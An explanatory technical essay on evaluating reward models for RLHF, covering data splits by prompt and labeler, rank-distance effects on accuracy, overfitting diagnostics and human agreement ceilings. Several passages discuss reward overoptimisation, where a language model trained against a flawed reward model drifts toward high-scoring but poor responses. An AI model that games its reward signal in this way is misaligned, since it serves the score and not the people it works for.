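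Ahmadian and colleagues consider it impractical in biology to keep all test items out of training, partly because some methods learn from the network of connections between items. Preference data is easier to divide. People compare responses only with other responses to the same prompt, so the data already consists of thousands of separate groups.

### Splitting by prompt and by person

A program should assign each prompt to the training or test set before it writes out any pairs. All responses to the prompt, and all judgements of those responses, should go in the same set. If two people rank the same five responses, putting one ranking in the training set and the other in the test set also leaks information, because people often agree. Nearly identical prompts should stay together for the same reason.

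For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, used at most 200 prompts from any one user, and split the data by user, so the validation and test sets contained no prompts from users in the training set. This split is a good test of whether a model can handle requests from new users, but it does not test whether the model can predict the preferences of new labelers, because the users wrote the prompts while hired labelers ranked the responses.

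In a separate experiment, OpenAI tested how well reward models predict the judgements of new labelers. It divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new labelers and 72.4% for those whose judgements were in the training data. The difference is small, but OpenAI had chosen all these labelers with a screening test and trained them on the same instructions, so people from the general public might differ more.

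Testing whether a reward model works for new people judging new prompts requires holding out both people and prompts. Suppose everyone has judged every prompt, and a developer reserves 20% of the people and 20% of the prompts for testing. The training set then contains 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the judgements, and only 4% come from new people judging new prompts. The remaining 32% cannot be used for training without weakening the test, but half of them can test the model on new prompts judged by familiar people, and the other half on familiar prompts judged by new people. Reporting these two results separately shows whether new prompts or new people reduce the model's accuracy more.

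### Adjacent pairs or whole rankings

Even with a clean split, accuracy depends on which pairs the test includes. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 60% of the pairs at rank distance 1, 70% at distance 2, 80% at distance 3 and 90% at distance 4. Its accuracy on the full set is

(4 × 60 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 80 + 1 × 90) / 10 = 70%,

but on adjacent pairs it is 60%. Anyone comparing a model trained on the full set with one trained on the minimal set therefore has to test both on the same pairs.

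Pairs of items ranked next to each other are the hardest test, but their labels are also the least reliable, so a model's prediction may be right even when it contradicts the label. Reporting accuracy separately for each rank distance is the most informative option and requires no extra labelling.

Another option is to count how often the model gives the best response the highest score, which is much harder than ordering two responses. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark with four candidates per prompt, one reward model ordered 70% of pairs correctly but picked the best candidate 49% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for pairs and 25% for the best candidate, so the lower figure does not indicate a worse model.

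The choice matters because developers mostly want to know how useful a reward model will be. They use reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, and for reinforcement learning. Test accuracy predicts usefulness for best-of-N sampling better than for reinforcement learning.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined whether a test with more responses per prompt better predicts how well a language model performs after optimisation. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each model in turn as the true human preferences and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The table gives the correlation between test results and the language model's performance after optimisation.

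| Test | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Best measure of rank agreement, five responses | 0.677 | 0.688 |

The gains are real but small, and the two-response figures varied by about 0.04 between samples. Ranking five responses also takes more work than comparing two. When Wen and colleagues held the number of human comparisons constant, extra responses still improved best-of-N results, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference to reinforcement learning.

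They also found that the most predictive test pairs for best-of-N contained a middling response and a poor one, such as C–E in the example. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs contained a good response and a middling one, such as A–C, probably because this training pushes the language model further towards high-scoring responses. The best test pairs were therefore not necessarily close neighbours or extremes.

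### Later evidence on test design

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found larger gains from additional responses. They tested 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where a solution is either right or wrong. They measured each model's overoptimisation, which is how far choosing solutions by reward score departs from choosing good ones. They then calculated how much of the variation in overoptimisation between models each test design explained (r²).

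| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Counted as correct | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | the pair | 0.03 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | the pair | 0.82 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from random models | all 9 pairs together | 0.94 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | all 9 pairs together | 0.94 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | each pair separately | 0.89 |

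Changing the solutions improved the results more than adding more of them. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so in the first design a reward model could often distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones by length or style. A developer with a limited budget should therefore first ensure that the responses in a test pair differ mainly in quality.

With only two levels of quality, none of these pairs can be inferred from the others, so the benefit of multiple responses didn't depend on redundant pairs. The designs that best predicted overoptimisation weren't the best at predicting results after reinforcement learning. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimisation but 0.74 for reinforcement learning, while another exceeded 0.83 for reinforcement learning.

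Scores on the best-of-four benchmark by Malik and colleagues were also a better guide to best-of-16 sampling than to reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. In 17 reinforcement learning runs, the benchmark helped identify poor reward models but hardly separated the decent ones. Results also dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model were trained from different starting models, even when the benchmark score was high.

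According to the theory in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Best-of-N only needs the best response to score highest. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, since nearly equal scores give the language model little to learn from.

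In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) add that some ranking errors do no harm. Reinforcement learning generally makes a response more likely only if its reward is above the language model's current average. If D and E both score below that average, swapping them changes little, but scoring E above A could teach the language model to write bad responses. Ordinary accuracy counts both errors equally.

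They therefore designed a measure that ignores errors when every rejected response scores below the average. With 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Wen and colleagues probably found higher correlations because their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, while these 13 came from different developers and differed in many ways.

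For best-of-N, a developer can therefore rely on a test in which the reward model picks the best of several responses to unseen prompts. No choice of test pairs yet predicts the results of reinforcement learning well enough to replace a trial run with the language model to be trained.

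## What does a gap between training and test accuracy show?

When a reward model orders nearly 90% of its training pairs correctly but under 60% of its test pairs, as Bao and colleagues reported, it has fitted labels without learning rules that work on new pairs. Chance can't produce a gap of 30 points in a large test. With n independent test pairs and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

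√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 0.7 percentage points for an accuracy of 60% on 5,000 pairs, the size of Bao and colleagues' test set. Pairs from the same scientist are not independent, so the real error is larger, but nowhere near 30 points.

The gap alone doesn't show why the model failed to generalise, or how much better it could have done. It can also narrow because training accuracy falls, which seems to explain most of the narrowing when Bao and colleagues switched to consecutive pairs. In one set of results, their general model, which they trained on four scientific fields together, had a training accuracy of 66.5%, averaged over the three criteria, and a test accuracy of 63.2%, averaged over the criteria and the fields. Training accuracy was more than 20 points lower than with the inferable pairs, while test accuracy may have been only three or four points higher. This is much stronger evidence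 that the model memorised the full set than that memorising it made the model much worse at judging new hypotheses.

Training accuracy also depends on when a program measures it. Many programs report a running figure, scoring each batch just before the model trains on it. If every prompt has only one pair, the running figure in the first epoch is a test accuracy, because every pair is new. On a shuffled full set, most pairs contain a response from an earlier batch, so memorisation partly inflates the figure. Scoring all the training pairs again after training gives a clearer measure. Bao and colleagues do not specify which kind of training accuracy they report.

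### The mix of easy and hard pairs

A gap can also arise because the training and test data contain different mixes of rank distances. Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 55%, 62%, 70% and 78% at rank distances 1 to 4, on both training and test responses. With five responses per prompt, it scores 62.4% on all pairs but 55% on adjacent pairs, so a developer who trains on all pairs and tests on adjacent pairs will find a gap of 7.4 points without any overfitting. Training on adjacent pairs and testing on all pairs would make test accuracy 7.4 points higher than training accuracy.

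Bao and colleagues removed inferable pairs from their test set, while the training accuracy of almost 90% presumably covers every pair the model trained on. The mix may therefore have widened their gap, but it can't explain all of it. In a ranking of five without ties, six of the ten pairs are inferable. Even if the model ordered all six correctly, an overall accuracy of 90% would require

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × a = 90%,

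so a, the accuracy on adjacent training pairs, must be at least 75%. A model that ranks the responses A, C, B, D, E fits this case exactly, with nine of the ten pairs right and three of the four adjacent ones. Ties leave a smaller share of inferable pairs, which raises the minimum. On adjacent pairs alone, the gap was therefore at least about 15 points. If the test pairs were consecutive in a randomly ordered list instead of a ranking, they had the same mix of distances as the full set, and the whole gap remains to be explained.

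### Epochs, scarce data and wrong labels

Training for several epochs can also make a reward model memorise its pairs, as Cohere found with *Command A*. The training curve can help identify this cause. When Verhoeven and colleagues extended five of their runs to ten epochs, the training loss kept dropping sharply at each new epoch. Inferable pairs repeat responses within an epoch, so their effect should appear earlier and more gradually.

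Turning each ranking into every possible pair can also hide a shortage of prompts. In Bao and colleagues' study, each scientist rated five hypotheses based on their own paper. The 25,139 rated hypotheses therefore form about 5,000 rankings, which could yield 50,000 pairs per criterion but cover only about 5,000 papers. Chemistry supplied 3% of the papers they collected. If chemists responded at the same rate as other scientists, there were about 150 chemistry rankings and at most 600 consecutive pairs.

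The model trained only on chemistry had a test accuracy of 47.6% on feasibility, compared with 59.1% for the general model on the same test. Its training accuracy was only 56.1%, so scarce data coincided with low accuracy in both training and testing, and with a fairly small gap between them. If chemistry also supplied 3% of the test pairs, the standard error is about 4 points, and 47.6% is indistinguishable from guessing. The 56.1% may be a copying error, because the results list the same training accuracy for all three criteria.

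Wrong labels don't create a gap by themselves. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, in the training and test data alike. A model that has learned the true preferences perfectly will agree with 80% of the labels in both. If it also memorises the wrong training labels, its training accuracy rises to 100%, while its test accuracy can't be expected to exceed 80%. Wrong test labels also make a model look worse than it is. If it orders 75% of the test pairs correctly by the true preferences, its measured accuracy will be

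0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%.

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) warns that a reward model can overfit, particularly on noisy data, if training ignores how far apart two responses are in quality. Bao and colleagues still reported overfitting with a margin loss, which takes this distance into account. They don't give the margin weight for those runs, and it may have been zero. In their later search for the best settings, they found weights of 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine.

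### A different test population

Test data can differ from training data in its labelers, prompts or responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's reward models were only 2.8 points less accurate on new labelers than on the labelers who supplied their training data. If all the test pairs were new, as seems likely, this gap comes from the change of labelers and doesn't show how closely the models fitted their training pairs.

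A change of task can matter far more. Three of the studies already discussed happened to test the same public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Task | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | mostly picking one correct response out of four | about 25% | 84.1% |
| *RMGAP*, best of four | picking the response in the style the prompt requests | 25% | 46.6% |
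| *RMGAP*, pairs | the same, with two responses | 50% | 68.0% |
| Bao and colleagues, pairs | predicting a scientist's ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability | 50% | 51%, 50% and 53% |

Nobody retrained the model between these tests, so its training method can't explain the differences in its scores. It had the highest score that Malik and colleagues list, but it predicted scientists' judgements only a little better than guessing would. A developer who trained it on chatbot preferences and tested it on scientific hypotheses would find a wide accuracy gap whether or not the training data contained inferable pairs.

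The format of a test can also lower scores. Malik and colleagues found that leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on their benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Part of the drop must occur because the correct response has to outscore three wrong responses instead of one. If a model orders 93% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it picks the best of four responses 0.93³ ≈ 80% of the time. Errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, so the format usually lowers accuracy by less than this.

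### Human agreement as a yardstick

People disagree about which response is better, so no reward model can predict every label. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

The reward models' accuracy of 72.4% for familiar labelers nearly equals the first figure, but this doesn't mean that they had reached the highest possible accuracy. Suppose each label independently matches the majority view with probability q. Two labels agree if both match it or both don't, so the rate of agreement is

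a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If all pairs are equally difficult, an agreement rate of a = 0.726 gives q = 0.836, so a model that always predicted the majority view would match 83.6% of individual labels. At the other extreme, people agree completely on 45.2% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two people would still agree 72.6% of the time, but the best possible accuracy would also be 72.6%. The limit on accuracy for InstructGPT's data therefore lies between 72.6% and 83.6%.

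Only one scientist rated each set of hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' study, so they used peer review to measure how often reviewers agree. They collected the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. For pairs of papers at the same conference, they checked whether, for example, the paper with the higher score from its first reviewer also had the higher score from its second. The scores gave the same order 61.0% of the time. By the same formula, the best possible accuracy would be between 61.0% and 73.5%.

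A training accuracy of almost 90% is far above this range, which suggests that the model had memorised details of individual ratings that no general rule would predict. But the comparison is rough, because the first reviewers of two papers are usually different people, and a strict reviewer may score a good paper lower than a lenient one scores a poor paper. Bao and colleagues therefore treat 61.0% as a floor that a reliable model should exceed. Their model also had to predict the ratings of only one scientist, whose hypotheses they included in the prompt. A person can be more consistent with their own earlier choices than with other people's.

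*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this kind of consistency. Participants compared two chatbot responses to their own questions, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If the formula applies here, even a model built for one person could predict at most 68% to 80% of that person's choices. The sample is small, with a standard error of about 5 points, and scientists judging ideas based on their own papers may be more consistent.

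These results also show how filtering the test data can raise accuracy without improving the model. The researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a clear preference, because people judged the others so inconsistently. Its accuracy of 72.8% is not comparable with a figure that includes those other pairs.

The way ties are counted can change the agreement rate between annotators even more. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and opposite verdicts 10.0% of the time. In the remaining 46.0%, one saw a tie and the other didn't. If those cases count as disagreements, the annotators disagreed 56.0% of the time; if they don't, the annotators disagreed only 10.0% of the time. A reward model that never sees ties in training or testing, like Bao and colleagues', should be compared with a human agreement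 rate that also leaves them out.

### Finding the cause of a gap

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on all 50,000 pairs from 5,000 rankings, each of five responses with no ties, and finds a wide gap between training and test accuracy. The developer can find the likely cause by breaking down the results and retraining the model with one change at a time.

The easiest check is to calculate training and test accuracy separately for each rank distance. If they match at every distance, the overall gap comes from the mix of pairs. A gap at every distance suggests that the model has memorised the responses in general. If the gap appears only for adjacent pairs, the model has probably memorised close calls or wrong labels.

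The developer should then test every model in the comparison on the same pairs, taken from prompts absent from the training data, because the test labels can otherwise be inferred from training pairs. The developer should also calculate each model's training accuracy on all ten pairs from each ranking, even for models trained on only four of them. If the model trained on the full set has a wider gap between training and test accuracy but equal or better test accuracy, the gap is no reason to remove the inferable pairs.

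The next comparison equalises the number of updates by training one model on the 20,000 adjacent pairs for two and a half epochs and another on the full set for one epoch. Each response then appears four times on average in both runs. If both models overfit equally, the inferable pairs do no harm beyond that caused by repetition and longer training. If only the model trained on the full set overfits, the choice of pairs also matters.

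A program can instead equalise the number of pairs by drawing four of the ten pairs at random from each ranking. Responses then appear 1.6 times on average, as in the adjacent set, but the mix of rank distances stays the same as in the full set. About 9% of the pairs are inferable, compared with 60% in the full set, because 75 of the 210 ways to choose four pairs include one inferable pair and the rest include none. If a model trained on these pairs overfits as badly as the one trained on the full set, the wide score gaps are a more likely cause than redundancy. If it does as well as the model trained on adjacent pairs, using fewer pairs is enough, and they don't need to be adjacent.

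Grouping the pairs by prompt tests repetition more directly. OpenAI's switch to per-prompt batching also changed the number of updates, but a developer can keep that number constant by using batches of 60 pairs in two runs. Each batch contains all ten pairs from each of six rankings in one run, and 60 pairs from the shuffled dataset in the other. Both runs make about 833 updates per epoch. If only the shuffled run overfits, the cause is that the same responses recur in separate updates. If both overfit, the developer should look at the weighting of the pairs, wrong labels and the number of prompts.

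Finally, the developer can replace every ranking with a random order of the same five responses and train again. The labels then contain no information about quality, so training accuracy above 50% measures memorisation. If the model reaches 90% on the shuffled rankings too, its 90% on the real ones is no evidence that it learned anything about quality. Repeating the test with only the adjacent pairs shows whether the full set is easier to memorise. Test accuracy well above 50% on random rankings would reveal a leak between the training and test data. Shuffling whole rankings matters because random labels for individual pairs would form cycles, which a model with a single score per response cannot fit.

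All these comparisons need several runs with different random seeds. They also need a learning rate tuned separately for each dataset, because a rate that suits 20,000 pairs may be too high for 50,000. Bao and colleagues tried 80 combinations of learning rate and margin weight, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.009. They don't report which settings produced the overfitting or whether they ran a separate search for the full set.

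### Why a small gap doesn't prove that a reward model is good

A small gap between training and test accuracy can be misleading. A reward model that scores responses at random has 50% accuracy on both, so its gap is zero. More often, a small gap is misleading because the model has learned a shortcut that also works on the test data.

Verhoeven and colleagues found such shortcuts in both of their datasets. The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and the reward models had learned to favour the styles of some over others. People had similar preferences, so this shortcut was often right. But when a person preferred a response from a generally unpopular language model, the reward models did much worse unless they had trained on that pair. The combination of language models that wrote the two responses predicted memorisation better than any other factor the researchers examined, including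 the gap between the ratings.

In Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the responses, but the reward models still learned patterns tied to how the researchers recruited participants. They did much worse on new users with at most a secondary education than on other new users. Almost all of these less educated users came from a second recruitment wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their command of English or the topics they discussed. The reward models never received education or recruitment data, so they must have learned the difference from the prompts and preferences.

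These findings are statistical associations and do not establish what caused the memorisation. The gap stays small if the test responses come from the same 21 language models as the training responses, because a preference for certain styles then raises both training and test accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing reward models on user groups or language models that were absent from the training data.

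A similar shortcut may have been available in Bao and colleagues' study. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and probable but less novel, and the reward model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses. A model could therefore predict many ratings on all three criteria from resemblance alone. This would also work for new scientists, so it would leave no gap between training and test accuracy, but the model would be a poor guide to which hypotheses are worth testing.

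Accuracy also does not measure the size of the difference between two scores. Malik and colleagues therefore included questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one but still score red far higher than green. Reinforcement learning could then teach a language model always to answer red.
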